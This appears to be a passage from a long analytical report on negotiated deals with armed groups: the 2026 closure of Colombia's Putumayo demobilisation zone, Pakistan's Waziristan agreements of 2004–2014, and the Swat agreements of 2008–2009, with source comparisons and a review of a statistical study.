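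By late July the plan had produced few results. Semana's *¿Qué pasará con los 99 disidentes de las Farc* (2026) called the disarmament in Putumayo the only tangible achievement of Petro's "Total Peace", and said its legal status was already uncertain because the incoming president intended to dismantle the policy.

### Closure under a new president

Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026 and ended the negotiations with armed groups. On 9 September he signed a resolution closing the Putumayo camp at the end of the month. The former fighters warned that an early closure would leave them vulnerable, according to Semana's *Incertidumbre por proceso de paz en Putumayo* (2026). They had left an armed group that still operated in the region and no longer had weapons to defend themselves.

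They sued, and on 24 September a judge in Puerto Asís halted the closure. Carvajal's *La ZUT para desmovilizados sigue abierta en el Putumayo* (2026) reports that the judge also ordered the state to provide food, health care and security for the 62 people who remained. Five days later the government issued a second closure order. Semana's *Gobierno ordena cierre de zona donde permanecen desmovilizados en Putumayo* (2026) reported that 66 people were still there and were to leave on 1 and 2 October with a humanitarian commission. The ombudsman's office asked the courts to intervene urgently. On 3 October Pulzo reported that the government had extended the deadline but had no clear plan for protecting or reintegrating the people in the zone.

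About a third of the original 99 had therefore left before the government's deadline. Mejía Serrano warned that they might take up arms again, and quoted someone who did not know where they had gone. Some may have gone home because the camp's future had been uncertain for weeks.

This closure affected people who had already done what they had agreed to do. A new president has every right to change a predecessor's peace policy, and a government may well decide that a camp for 99 people is not worth its cost while nearly 2,000 of their former comrades are still armed. The commitment problem usually concerns a group that grows stronger during a truce, but the fighters in Putumayo gave up their weapons first and then had only the courts to hold the state to its promises. Other groups could reasonably conclude that it is safer to stay armed until the next election.

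The arrest of Andrés Rojas had already given them a reason for doubt. Rojas, a CNEB negotiator known as Araña, was attending talks in Bogotá in February 2025 when prosecutors detained him at the request of the United States. The government had suspended the Colombian warrants against the group's delegates, but prosecutors said international notices took precedence. Petro later approved the extradition but postponed it so that Rojas could keep negotiating from prison.

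### Whether small zones cause disarmament

One objection to this record is that only weak or willing groups accept small zones. The PRT had 200 fighters and asked for its camps. Quintín Lame had 157 and agreed to disarm before gathering them. A group that wants to stop fighting has little reason to object to checkpoints, while one that plans to use the zone for war will demand a larger area and refuse inspection. On this view, the terms of a zone mostly reflect what the group already intended.

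The FARC offers the best comparison because it accepted both kinds of zone. In 1998, when it was winning battles, it demanded five municipalities and blocked international inspection. In 2017 it moved into 26 small sites under UN observation, but by then it had lost many of its fighters and spent years negotiating a final agreement. It had decided to end the war before it accepted the smaller zones, so this comparison supports the objection more than it answers it.

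The objection is less convincing as an account of everything that happened inside the zones. Soldiers at the PRT's checkpoints could stop an abduction whether or not the group had intended to disarm. The UN's containers made it harder for a reluctant commander to take his weapons back. Even a group that sincerely wants peace has members who do not, and supervision can hold them to their leaders' decision. This matters less than persuading a group to disarm, but it would have helped civilians in the Caguán a good deal.

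At Ralito, the AUC accepted a small zone and monitoring, but its commanders still used the zone as a refuge. Accepting these conditions is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. In the successful guerrilla camps, by contrast, nearly the whole group entered, usually with disarmament as the stated aim. A government that copies only the small area and the foreign monitors may supervise a camp well while the armed group carries on outside it.

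The Clan del Golfo could have shown whether a strong group would disarm in small zones. Fundación Ideas para la Paz (FIP) noted that it was Colombia's largest illegal armed group when it agreed to the three zones, so weakness cannot easily explain its agreement. But a strong group gives up very little by agreeing to a small zone until its fighters have to enter and hand over their weapons. The first list of 29 names would have committed only a tiny part of its force.

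## Pakistan's deals with commanders in Waziristan, 2004–2014

Pakistan's early deals with militants, unlike Colombia's zones, set no boundaries. Between 2004 and 2006 the government made three agreements in Waziristan, a mountainous region on the Afghan border. It promised to leave certain commanders alone and wanted them, in return, to stop attacking its soldiers and sheltering foreign fighters. Two of the agreements broke down into fighting within months. The third seems to have calmed North Waziristan for a while, but American officers said attacks just across the border in Afghanistan rose sharply.

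### How Pakistan governed the tribal areas

Until 2018 North and South Waziristan belonged to the tribal areas, border districts that Pakistan governed under a separate law, the Frontier Crimes Regulation. An official called the political agent ran each district by dealing with the elders of its tribes. If one man attacked the state, the state could punish his whole tribe. According to South Asian Voices' *Imran Khan and the Elusive Mainstreaming of FATA*, the state could hold tribesmen hostage, demolish homes or entire villages, and exile tribes, and the victims had no right to go to a proper court. In early 2004 the government fined the Ahmadzai Wazir tribe 5.4 million rupees for failing to stop attacks on government positions, according to Mohammed's *Spiralling into Chaos*.

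This system was harsh, but it needed few soldiers because the elders did much of the policing. It worked only as long as they could control the younger men.

Afghan, Arab, Uzbek and Chechen fighters fled to Pakistan's tribal areas after the United States drove the Taliban from power in Afghanistan in late 2001. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Recent Developments in Waziristan*, the Pakistani and American governments had encouraged fighters to use the region against the Soviets in the 1980s. Pakistan's army entered the tribal areas in 2002, for the first time since independence, but President Pervez Musharraf took the problem seriously only after two attempts on his life in December 2003.

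Pakistan eventually mobilised 70,000 to 80,000 men against an estimated 600 to 700 foreign fighters. Many people believed the army also wanted to bring the tribal areas under central control for the first time, which would help explain the size of the force.

Early in the campaign, on 28 February 2004, paramilitary troops fired on a van near Wana, the main town of South Waziristan, and killed 13 people, including a child. An army spokesman said they had fired in self-defence, but local people denied that anyone had shot at the troops, according to a 2004 report by Amnesty International. In March the army suffered heavy casualties when it tried to seize Kalusha, the home village of the young commander Nek Muhammad, and a month later it made peace with him.

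### Shakai, 2004

On 24 April hundreds of people gathered at a religious school in Shakai, near Wana. Lieutenant General Safdar Hussain, the army commander for the region, pardoned Nek Muhammad and four other wanted militants. The men gave him a rifle, a pistol and an old sword. One official called this a surrender, but Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that neither the general nor the militants used the word in their speeches.

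The five men promised to live peacefully and not to use Pakistani soil against any other country. Hussain announced 91 million rupees in development spending and released 50 of the 163 people the army had captured in March. He gave foreign militants until 30 April to register with the authorities. Those who registered could stay if their tribal hosts vouched for them. The army did not withdraw from the area.

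The agreement was only verbal, and it was in trouble from the first day. Nek Muhammad told Dawn's reporter that there were no foreign militants in the area, while an Uzbek with a Kalashnikov guarded him. He also said he would continue jihad. In May he denied that he had ever agreed to register foreigners. Mahmood Shah, the government's security secretary for the tribal areas, asked why Nek Muhammad had then requested more time to do it. By that point the government had extended the registration deadline to 10 May, the twelfth extension since October, according to Dawn's *Tribesmen resist registration*.

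The lack of a written text hampered the hunt for foreign fighters, for which the Ahmadzai Wazir had raised 1,800 armed volunteers. Dawn's *Lashkar drops militants' hunt* reported that their commander called off the hunt until the government made the terms clear, because he would have a case against Nek Muhammad only if registration had been part of the deal. A document would have given Nek Muhammad's own tribe grounds to act against him, though it probably would not have changed his mind.

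In June the government revoked the pardon and attacked again. A missile killed Nek Muhammad that month. Arab News attributed the strike to Pakistani troops at the time, but Khattak, in his review for the Combating Terrorism Center, attributes it to an American drone.

Some sources date the April 2004 Shakai agreement with the militants to July because a second agreement has the same name. On 5 July, after Nek Muhammad's death, the elders of several tribes in Shakai signed a pledge not to shelter any local or foreign terrorist, to hand over anyone who did, and to provide volunteers when the army asked for help. A translation appears in the Peace Agreements Database's *Shakai Peace Agreement* (2004).

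The July text also mentions 40 million rupees, a quarter of it in cash. The database's summary treats this as a grant to the tribes, but it may have been a bond that they put up. Part of the passage is illegible, and the next sentence lets the government confiscate "the collateral" if the tribes break their word. A bond would also fit the old practice of holding a whole tribe responsible.

In November 2004 the government made new agreements with Nek Muhammad's former associates, again in return for a promise to live peacefully and deny sanctuary to foreigners. This time it paid some of them directly. The commanders said they needed to repay money that al-Qaeda had given them to fight the army. Hussain told reporters that the commanders first asked for 170 million rupees and then for 50 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cash weans tribes from Al Qaeda*. Dawn's *Militants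 were paid to repay Al Qaeda debt* reports that two men received 15 million rupees each from a secret fund and two others received 1 million each from the same fund, a total of roughly $540,000 at the time.

Khattak lists these payments among the terms of the April deal, but Dawn's account is probably more reliable because it dates from a few months after the payments and names the recipients. Pakistan's money went to al-Qaeda if the commanders were telling the truth about their debt, and otherwise the commanders kept it.

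By early 2005, government officials said that only 100 to 150 foreign fighters remained in South Waziristan, although tribal sources put the number in the hundreds. Even if the official figure was right, the deals may have contributed little to the decline. The army had fought in the area for much of the previous year, and many of the foreigners had reportedly moved to Pakistan's cities.

### Sararogha, 2005

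Baitullah Mehsud was the leading Taliban commander among the Mehsuds, South Waziristan's other large tribe. By early 2005 the fighting had spread into Mehsud territory, and the government hoped to contain it. On 7 February he signed an agreement in a field near the fort at Sararogha, in front of about 900 people. His armed followers shouted "Down with America" while a few soldiers watched through binoculars.

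The *Srarogha Peace Agreement* (2005), held in the Peace Agreements Database, has six short clauses. Baitullah and his allies received an amnesty for past offences in return for promising to stop attacking the state and to deny shelter to foreign militants. The Mehsud tribe promised to hand over any of Baitullah's men who returned to sabotage. The agreement did not require disarmament, provide for inspections, or mention attacks in Afghanistan. Khattak reports that the government also agreed to compensate the militants for damaged homes. The text omits this, so the two sides presumably agreed on it separately.

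Mahmood Shah told Dawn that Mehsud elders had given unlimited personal sureties for Baitullah's good behaviour (*Amnesty granted to militant leader*, 2005). Shah called the agreement Baitullah's "unconditional surrender", but Baitullah said he had not surrendered and asked the government to remove its checkpoints.

The elders' unlimited surety gave the government very little leverage over Baitullah in practice. If he broke his promises, the government could ruin the elders, but this would not hurt him, and the elders had no force capable of stopping him. The old system of collective responsibility assumed that elders had more power than the men they vouched for, but by 2005 those men had more power than the elders in much of South Waziristan.

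One Pakistani newspaper reported that senior Taliban leaders had urged Baitullah to sign so that the movement could concentrate on Afghanistan. The Jamestown Foundation thought this plausible and predicted that the Taliban would avoid antagonising Pakistan in the hope that it would tolerate them. On that reading, the agreement was meant from the start to restrain the militants in Pakistan but not in Afghanistan, and both signatories were content to leave Afghanistan out of the text.

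The prediction was only partly right. Abdullah Mehsud, another commander, refused to join the deal, and gunmen killed two journalists on their way home from the ceremony. Khattak found that clashes between the army and the Taliban in South Waziristan increased over the following months. Baitullah later led the Pakistani Taliban against the state.

### What happened to the elders

Khattak argues that the Sararogha deal raised Baitullah above the tribal elders, as the Shakai deal had raised Nek Muhammad. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan tries amnesty to stem tribal support for Al Qaeda* described the officers at Shakai embracing the pardoned men in front of the tribes.

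Khattak writes that Nek Muhammad's faction then began to assassinate the elders who had helped negotiate the Shakai agreement. *Chasing an elusive truce* (Yousafzai, 2025) names Mirza Alam Khan, his son Farooq, and Faridoon, a former senator, among the earliest victims of targeted killing in the tribal areas. Farooq's brother, Ali Wazir, later became a leader of the Pashtun rights movement PTM.

These killings damaged every later agreement. The government needed elders to broker deals, guarantee them and report violations, but an elder who did any of these things risked being murdered. The army could not protect the elders who had arranged its promise of safety to the militants.

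It is hard to say how much the deals contributed to the elders' decline. The militants had money, weapons and foreign allies before anyone negotiated with them, and Nek Muhammad had become known for fighting off the army in March 2004. The state had also discredited the elders by fining their tribes for attacks they could not prevent. By recognizing the militants, the deals probably sped up a decline that had already begun. The murders of elders did more harm than the deals, although the deals suggested that the state would overlook the killings.

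Khattak's other main criticism is that the government never enforced its demands that militants disarm or surrender foreign fighters. This fits Shakai, where the government kept extending the deadline. The written agreement at Sararogha, however, contained no demand for disarmament, so the government had none to enforce.

### The North Waziristan accord of September 2006

By then the fighting had spread to North Waziristan, where army offensives in 2006 left hundreds dead and increased support for clerics who backed the Taliban. The militants declared a ceasefire on 25 June, and the two sides signed an accord on 5 September on a college football field in the main town, Miranshah. Armed Taliban guarded the ceremony and stopped journalists from filming it.

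The accord was more detailed than the earlier ones. In the Peace Agreements Database's version, *Peace Agreement in North Waziristan (Miranshah Peace Accord)* (2006), the local side promised that nobody would attack the security forces, carry out targeted killings, set up a parallel administration or enter neighbouring districts. Nobody would cross into Afghanistan to fight, but people could still cross to trade or visit relatives. Foreigners had to leave Pakistan, but those unable to leave could stay if they remained peaceful. In return, the government would free its prisoners, return captured vehicles, remove its new road checkpoints and station tribal police at the old ones.

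This text names the elders of the Utmanzai tribe as the second party and does not list the Taliban as a signatory. However, Dawn's *Waziristan accord signed* (2006) reported that seven militants signed for the Taliban's council. The commanders Hafiz Gul Bahadur and Sadiq Noor sent representatives instead of attending. Dawn also reported terms missing from the translation, including government promises to carry out no ground or air operations against the militants and to compensate innocent tribesmen for deaths and damage. Militants could display their weapons but not carry heavy ones.

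Naming the elders let the government present the accord as an agreement with the tribes. It also made the elders formally responsible for promises that only the militants could keep, as had happened at Sararogha. The exception for foreigners who could not leave was broad enough to cover almost any foreigner, and a militant spokesman was already saying there were none.

A committee of ten elders, clerics and officials was to monitor the accord. None of them was independent of both sides, and the elders and clerics lived among armed men who could kill them for an unfavourable report. Once the army left its checkpoints for its camps and forts, the government could no longer check for itself who was using the roads.

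The government claimed a "marked improvement" in its account of the results, which the database prints with the accord. It said that attacks on officials and security forces had completely ceased, that there had been no targeted killings of elders or journalists since the signing, that displaced people had gone home, and that schools and shops had reopened. Some of this is credible, since the Pakistani army did not report an attack of its own in North Waziristan until January 2007, when its helicopters hit trucks that it suspected insurgents were using. But the government was defending a controversial accord, so it had a strong incentive to present the results favorably, and it gave no figures. It also did not list any fall in attacks on Afghanistan, which the accord was supposed to stop.

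### Attacks across the border

In late September 2006 an American officer said that these attacks had tripled in eastern Afghanistan since 31 July, according to an Associated Press story that Fox News published as *U.S.: Attacks Along Afghan-Pakistan Border Increased After Truce*. Voice of America also reported a tripling, but counted from 5 September. Both reports could be true only if attacks hardly rose in August, which seems unlikely because the Associated Press counted 29 Afghan police and soldiers killed in July and 62 in August.

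By January 2007 the officers were reporting a fourfold rise since the signing. The Washington Times (2007) described 150 fighters who drove to the border in six trucks and crossed into Afghanistan's Khost province to attack an American base. US and allied forces killed most of them. An intelligence officer said in Associated Press' *U.S. officials say Taliban attacks have surged* (2007) that American troops had urged Pakistani forces at a border post opposite Khost to stop infiltrators, but that the Pakistanis did nothing.

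None of these officers gave monthly counts for the border districts. They did release annual totals for Afghanistan as a whole:

| Type of attack | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attacks | 27 | 139 |
| Roadside bombs | 783 | 1,677 |
| Direct attacks with small arms, grenades and other weapons | 1,558 | 4,542 |

The accord covered less than four months of 2006, and much of that year's fighting took place around Kandahar, far from North Waziristan. American officers acknowledged that their own offensives had caused some of the increase. Pakistan's foreign ministry blamed the violence on insurgents deep inside Afghanistan.

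Dawn's *Border complicates Afghan war* cites American military data showing that attacks in Paktika, an Afghan province bordering Waziristan, rose by about 30 per cent in 2007 and more than quadrupled between 2003 and 2007. Attacks had therefore at least tripled by 2006, growing by an average of about 45 per cent a year. Growth was slower in 2007, when the accord was in force for roughly half the year. This suggests that the accord added to a trend that had begun years earlier, though attacks may still have risen sharply in late 2006.

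The accord probably made cross-border attacks easier. Fighters who no longer had to defend themselves against the Pakistani army had more time to fight in Afghanistan, and nobody at the checkpoints stopped them. According to Fox News, the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, similarly found in 2006 that fighting had declined in Pakistan while cross-border attacks grew more severe, with Pakistani militants taking part. The fourfold figure is too uncertain to show how large the accord's effect was.

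### Al-Qaeda's refuge

In July 2007 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the main judgements of an intelligence estimate, *The Terrorist Threat to the US Homeland*. The intelligence agencies concluded that al-Qaeda had "protected or regenerated" important parts of its ability to attack the United States, including a safe haven in Pakistan's tribal areas.

The published judgements are only indirect evidence about the accord. They do not mention it or separate North Waziristan from the other tribal districts, and al-Qaeda had sheltered in the tribal areas since late 2001. But the agencies began work on the estimate in October 2006, a month after the signing, and approved it on 21 June 2007. If the foreigners had left Pakistan as the accord required, the agencies would probably not have found a safe haven there.

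The White House itself linked the agreement to al-Qaeda's recovery. President George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, said that the agreement had worked for neither Pakistan nor the United States (White House, *Press Briefing by White House Homeland Security Advisor Fran Townsend*, 2007). But the administration was under pressure to explain the recovery, and reporters at the briefing kept asking whether the war in Iraq was to blame, so the failed agreement was a more convenient explanation.

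### The Red Mosque and the rise of the TTP

In July 2007 Pakistani forces stormed the Red Mosque in Islamabad, where armed militants and religious students had barricaded themselves inside. Militants in North Waziristan renounced the accord within days. Townsend said on 17 July that Pakistan had lost nearly 80 soldiers in two weeks.

The siege may have ended an accord that was already failing. The News International's *Pakistan, TTP negotiating seventh peace pact* dates the breakdown to 20 May, seven weeks before the assault on the mosque. The Pakistani army had attacked in North Waziristan in January, and American pressure on Musharraf was growing. But the siege gave militants across the country a shared grievance and angered many religious people who had no stake in a dispute about checkpoints.

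In December 2007, militant factions announced that they had formed the Tehrik-i-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), with Baitullah Mehsud as leader. Yousafzai traces its foundations to 2006, when Baitullah was working with foreign fighters and the Afghan Taliban. By then he had been under an amnesty for more than a year and had become the most powerful man in his area. The CIA later blamed him for the assassination of former prime minister Benazir Bhutto, also in December 2007.

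The Sararogha agreement probably helped Baitullah build the TTP, but it cannot fully explain the group's rise. The army was already fighting his men during much of that time. The TTP also drew in factions from places where Pakistan had made no deal, and the Red Mosque siege brought it recruits.

Pakistan again fought and negotiated with Baitullah in 2008. It launched an offensive in South Waziristan in January, which ended with a truce in May. Dawn reported that both sides carried out some terms of a draft accord before anyone signed it, including a troop pullback and a prisoner exchange. The government thus gave up some leverage early, though lifting the road blockades also let hundreds of thousands of displaced Mehsuds go home. An American drone killed Baitullah in August 2009.

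### A statistical test

Rehman, Nasir and Shahbaz (2017), in *What Have We Learned?*, tested whether Pakistan's peace accords and military operations changed the number of terrorist attacks. They counted attacks nationwide for each month from 1974 to 2015 and marked the months when each policy was in force. They then used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely, to estimate how far attacks in those months differed from what the long-term trend and other factors would predict.

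Each estimate is a coefficient that can be converted into a percentage change in the expected number of attacks. For example, a coefficient of −0.362 multiplies the expected number by e^−0.362, or about 0.70, a reduction of 30 per cent. The table gives the estimates for the three Waziristan agreements as percentage changes. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

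| Agreement | 1974–2015, accords only | 1974–2015, with military operations | 2001–2015, accords only | 2001–2015, with military operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakai | −7% | +10% | +13% | +15%* |
| Sararogha | +22% | +40%* | +17% | +3% |
| North Waziristan | +14%* | −7%* | −10% | −30%* |

Rehman and colleagues conclude that the accords had no significant effect on violence. That is a fair summary of the overall pattern, but the estimates are unstable. The North Waziristan accord appears to increase attacks by 14 per cent or reduce them by 30 per cent, depending on the years and the other policies included in the model. These two results contradict each other, although both are statistically significant.

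The overlap between agreements makes this problem worse. Rehman and colleagues treat the Sararogha agreement as lasting until August 2007, long after fighting had resumed. The North Waziristan accord falls entirely within that period, so the model has to divide the same months between two agreements.

National figures are also a poor test of a local deal. A truce in North Waziristan could work while bombings increased in Karachi for other reasons. The data leave out attacks in Afghanistan, so a commander who moved all his fighting across the border would look peaceful.

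The estimate for the Red Mosque has a similar problem. There were about three times as many attacks in July 2007 as the model predicted. But militants renounced the North Waziristan accord in the same month, and one month of national data cannot separate the effects of the two events.

Rehman (2018), in *Does Military Intervention Reduce Violence?*, used a better design for studying the tribal areas. He compared changes in violence within individual districts between 2001 and 2011 and found that the army's presence reduced violence there. The 2017 paper found that most military operations increased attacks nationwide. Both findings could be true if militants fled from one district and attacked elsewhere, which is the 2017 paper's explanation for its result. Rehman did not test any of the deals, but his finding gives some reason to worry that the ones that sent soldiers back to their forts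 led to more violence.

### Hafiz Gul Bahadur and the 2014 offensive

Hafiz Gul Bahadur, whose representative had signed the 2006 accord, later kept to an unwritten understanding with the government. Under its terms in 2012, according to Khattak, Gul Bahadur would not attack Pakistani interests and Pakistan would not attack him. His fighters moved freely around North Waziristan and fought mainly in Afghanistan. Yousafzai recalls that people called them "good Taliban".

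This arrangement probably lasted until 2014, far longer than the deals with Nek Muhammad and Baitullah, and is the clearest case of selective restraint in Pakistan. In June 2012, in a dispute with the United States over drone strikes, Gul Bahadur banned polio vaccination in his area. Children there missed their vaccinations, but he said the treaty with Pakistan would stand.

The understanding may have lasted because Gul Bahadur had to give up so little. He did not have to disarm, expel foreigners or stop fighting the war he cared about most. Each side could easily tell whether the other was keeping the bargain, because an attack on a convoy or an air raid is hard to hide, and each could retaliate if the other broke it. A deal like this needs no committee or guarantor as long as both sides prefer it to fighting each other.

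But the deal may not have caused the restraint. Khattak found that none of the agreements with factions involved in attacks inside Pakistan lasted more than a few months. The agreement that lasted was with a commander whose main enemy was already in Afghanistan, and he might have refrained from attacking Pakistan as long as it didn't attack him, even without an explicit agreement. No published count separates his faction's attacks from those of other groups, so the evidence for his restraint comes mainly from journalists and analysts who followed the region.

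The arrangement spared Pakistan's army a major campaign against Gul Bahadur while it fought militants in six other places, including Swat, Bajaur and South Waziristan, between 2008 and 2010. Afghans suffered much of the resulting harm. Pakistan suffered too, because North Waziristan also became a refuge for the TTP, which was killing large numbers of Pakistanis. The promise not to attack Gul Bahadur made it harder for the army to attack militants near him.

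Judging from the totals in Rehman and colleagues, Pakistan had about 209 terrorist attacks between late 2001 and the end of 2005, and 10,629 over the next ten years. These figures include attacks by separatists and other groups as well as the Taliban. Suicide bombings, once almost unknown in Pakistan, became frequent and hit markets and shrines, according to The Intercept's *After Years of Violence Pakistan Is Winning Its Fight Against Terrorism* (2016). On 8 June 2014 TTP militants attacked Karachi's airport, and within days the army launched a major offensive in North Waziristan. The offensive seems to have ended the understanding with Gul Bahadur.

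Rehman and colleagues estimate that there were about 17 fewer attacks a month from June 2014 to the end of 2015 than there would otherwise have been. They cannot attribute this to the offensive alone, because in January 2015, after the TTP massacred students and staff at a school in Peshawar, the government also adopted a national plan that included military trials and action against militants' funding. Rehman and colleagues also warn that the attacks that still took place were among the deadliest.

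The offensive drove most of the fighters into Afghanistan, and by 2020 they were stepping up attacks on Pakistani forces again, according to Reuters' *Attacks surge in northwest Pakistan as Afghan peace effort brings shifting sands* (2020). Gul Bahadur's group eventually became an enemy of Pakistan too. In 2025 Yousafzai reported that Pakistan was pressing the Afghan government to help it reach a settlement with the TTP and its factions, including Gul Bahadur's.

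## Pakistan's deals in Swat, 2008–2009

Swat had police, colleges, a ski resort and elected politicians, whereas Pakistan had long ruled the border region of Waziristan through tribal elders. The provincial government made two deals in Swat, one with the local Taliban in May 2008 and another in February 2009 with a cleric who hoped to persuade them to stop fighting. The second deal brought in Islamic courts, meeting a demand much older than the Taliban.

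### A settled district with an old grievance

Swat was a princely state until it merged into Pakistan in 1969. It then became part of the Provincially Administered Tribal Areas, which were separate from the tribal areas on the border. The government of the North-West Frontier Province (now Khyber Pakhtunkhwa) ran Swat, and Pakistanis usually called it a settled district. But new laws applied there only if the provincial governor ordered it with the president's approval, so the provincial government could promise Islamic courts but not create them alone.

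For *Modes and Scale of Conflict in Pakistan's Swat Valley (1989-2008)*, Hussain (2011) interviewed fifty people in each of Swat's seven sub-districts. Older residents remembered the princely state's justice fondly. A 55-year-old farmer said the ruler's men used to arrest murderers within a day and judges decided cases within hours. Others recalled forced labour. The ruler had also banned political parties.

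In 1975 the federal government moved cases from the regular courts to the deputy commissioner, each district's senior official, who relied on councils of local landowners. Lawyers challenged this system, and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1994. That year a religious movement demanding Islamic law brought the administration to a standstill, and instead of simply restoring the ordinary courts, the province offered clerics to advise the judges. A 1999 regulation gave the clerics more influence, but the movement kept campaigning.

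The grievance was therefore real, but it was mainly about slow, expensive and corrupt justice, and did not mean that people wanted clerics to govern them. The Pakistani magazine Newsline (2009) pointed out that secular and liberal parties won every seat in Malakand Division, the seven districts that include Swat, in the February 2008 elections.

### Fazlullah and Sufi Muhammad

Sufi Muhammad, a cleric from the neighbouring district of Dir, founded the movement behind the 1994 protests, the Tehrik-e-Nifaz-e-Shariat-e-Mohammadi (TNSM, the Movement for the Enforcement of Islamic Law). In October 2001 he led about 10,000 men into Afghanistan to fight the Americans, and Pakistan imprisoned him when he returned.

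His son-in-law Fazlullah went with him. Afterwards Fazlullah worked as a chairlift operator in Swat and started an illegal FM radio station. Most of his supporters came from families with little or no land, according to Hussain, and he voiced their frustrations in his broadcasts. Older women, many of them uneasy about how quickly younger women's lives were changing, gave money for his religious school at Imam Dheri. He built a militia and later headed the Swat branch of the TTP.

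The authorities had already made a deal with Fazlullah in May 2007, letting him keep broadcasting in return for promises to support polio vaccination and girls' education and to close his training camps. Long War Journal's *Pakistani government inks peace deal with Swat Taliban* (2008) reports that he broke these promises well before the Red Mosque siege gave him a reason to. His men overran much of Swat and neighbouring Shangla that year. The army announced victory in December, but Hussain found during fieldwork that the militia's recruitment and training centres were intact.

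### The agreement of May 2008

The new provincial government was a coalition of two secular parties, the Awami National Party (ANP) and the Pakistan People's Party. It freed Sufi Muhammad in April 2008 and signed a 16-point agreement with Fazlullah's envoys on 21 May. In the text published by PA-X as *North West Frontier Province Government's Agreement with the Taliban* (2008), the Taliban accepted the authority of the provincial and central governments. They promised to stop attacks, close their training centres, hand over fighters from outside the area and allow girls to go to school. The government agreed to introduce Islamic law, review prisoners' cases for release, pay compensation and withdraw the army gradually.

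Both sides took some early steps. Dawn's *Peace deal in Swat starts paying off* (2008) reported that 800 Taliban left their hilltop positions and went home within a week. But Dawn's *Swat Taliban renounce militancy* reported that immediately after the signing, a Taliban commander in the village of Peochar announced that his own court would settle a land dispute that Sunday. He evidently thought he could keep his own authority while accepting the government's.

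The deal broke down over whether the troops should leave first or the Taliban should disarm first. Khattak, in his review for the Combating Terrorism Center, writes that the Taliban refused to surrender their arms "as stipulated in the agreement". But the South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Text of the North West Frontier Province Government’s agreement with the Taliban* (2008), reprinted from a Pakistani newspaper published the day after the signing, has no clause requiring this. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan reaches truce with militant faction* also reported that the militants had not agreed to disarm. The nearest clauses banned private militias, the display of arms and unlicensed weapons. An official could reasonably read these as requiring Fazlullah's men to disarm, while the men could read them as requiring only that they keep their guns out of sight.

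The clause on troops was just as vague. The withdrawal would be "gradual" and depend on security, with no dates. If the army left first, the Taliban could keep the valley, and if the Taliban disarmed first, the army could arrest them. An exchange in small steps, such as one army post for one store of mortars, might have reduced the risk to both sides, but the agreement did not provide for one. The committee that oversaw the agreement had four officials and five Taliban members, so it had no neutral member to settle which side should move first.

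Within a month the militants were attacking officials, government buildings and schools, and the army resumed its campaign. People in the upper valley told Hussain that the deal had given Fazlullah's militia a chance to reorganise. This is plausible, but there are no counts of his fighters before and after the deal, and the militia had survived the 2007 offensive largely intact.

Jamestown Foundation's *The Return of Shari’a Law to Pakistan’s Swat Region* reports that 12,000 government troops failed to subdue about 3,000 militants, although Pakistani security officials put the militants' strength at 6,000 to 8,000. About half of the district's 1,600 police resigned or went on long leave. The Taliban burned more than 300 girls' schools and hung bodies in a square in Mingora, Swat's main town. By February 2009 the conflict had killed about 1,200 civilians and driven out roughly 500,000 of the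 area's 1.5 million people. Fazlullah controlled more than 80 per cent of Swat before the government made him any further offer.

### What the February 2009 deal contained

This time the province negotiated with Sufi Muhammad. On 16 February 2009 its ministers and three of his deputies signed a declaration that all laws on the judicial system in conflict with sharia were void in Malakand Division and the neighbouring district of Kohistan. Dawn reported that the new courts would start work only after peace returned. The chief minister, Ameer Haider Hoti, said troops would stay but would only respond to attacks. Sufi Muhammad's followers would go to Swat and try to persuade the Taliban to disarm. The Taliban did not sign the declaration.

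Many accounts give more demanding terms. The Islamabad Policy Research Institute's *Swat Peace Accord* (2009) lists 14 points under the date of 16 February, including gradual army withdrawal, the surrender of heavy weapons and a ban on training camps. However, Long War Journal had published almost the same list, word for word, in May 2008. Somebody probably attached the old list to the new deal.

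| Subject | Agreement of May 2008 | Declaration and announcement of February 2009 | List published as the February 2009 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic law | To apply in Malakand Division | To apply once peace returned | To apply in Malakand Division |
| Troops | Gradual withdrawal, depending on security | To stay, but only respond to attacks | Gradual withdrawal |
| Weapons | No display, licensed arms only | TNSM to urge the Taliban to disarm | No display, surrender of heavy weapons |
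| Training camps | To close | Not mentioned | Banned |

The two sides may have agreed on further terms in private. Human Rights Watch's *Pakistan* (2009) said in April that the government had not formally released the full agreement, but that it was known to include an army withdrawal and the release of all Taliban prisoners. There is little reason to think that Fazlullah promised to hand in his heavy weapons. South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Incidents involving Tehreek-e-Nafaz-e-Shariat-e-Mohammadi (TNSM)* records that when reporters asked about disarmament on 15 February, his spokesman, Muslim Khan, said it would depend on what the authorities did.

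On 4 March the province and the TNSM reached a 17-point understanding. The points that Newsline later printed included complaint boxes outside government offices, women's right to inherit property and a ban on music centres. None of them dealt with troops or weapons.

### The truce and the new courts

Fazlullah announced a ten-day ceasefire on 15 February, and Hoti offered a permanent one in return. Thousands of people joined Sufi Muhammad's peace march two days later. Musa Khankhel, a journalist, disappeared while covering the march, and his body was found within hours.

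Violence fell after the signing. The Taliban had burned hundreds of schools, but they blew up no government schools from then until early May, according to Dawn. On 8 March both sides removed checkpoints in Swat. But the state had stopped contesting most of the valley, so the Taliban had less reason to fight.

Militants still attacked soldiers who moved around during the truce. On 3 March they killed two who were fetching water. The army called this a violation, but Sufi Muhammad blamed the troops for moving without telling his group. His remark shows that he thought the truce left the army without control of the area, since soldiers needed permission even to collect water. Nine days later militants seized 20 policemen who were escorting a procession of newly appointed judges, and freed them after Sufi Muhammad intervened.

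By 12 April, the government had released 53 of the 220 prisoners on a Taliban list, in small groups. At least one returned to the fighting. Hayat Khan, a recently freed commander, died on 27 March in a clash that began when militants reportedly fired on an army supply convoy.

Sufi Muhammad complained that the government was moving too slowly on the courts. In March he warned Swat's existing judges to stay out of court, and the provincial government told them to stay home. President Asif Ali Zardari had said he would not approve the new law until peace returned, but he signed it on 13 April, hours after an almost unanimous vote in the National Assembly. He gave up the government's main bargaining tool when Taliban fighters from Swat were already occupying parts of Buner, the next district to the south.

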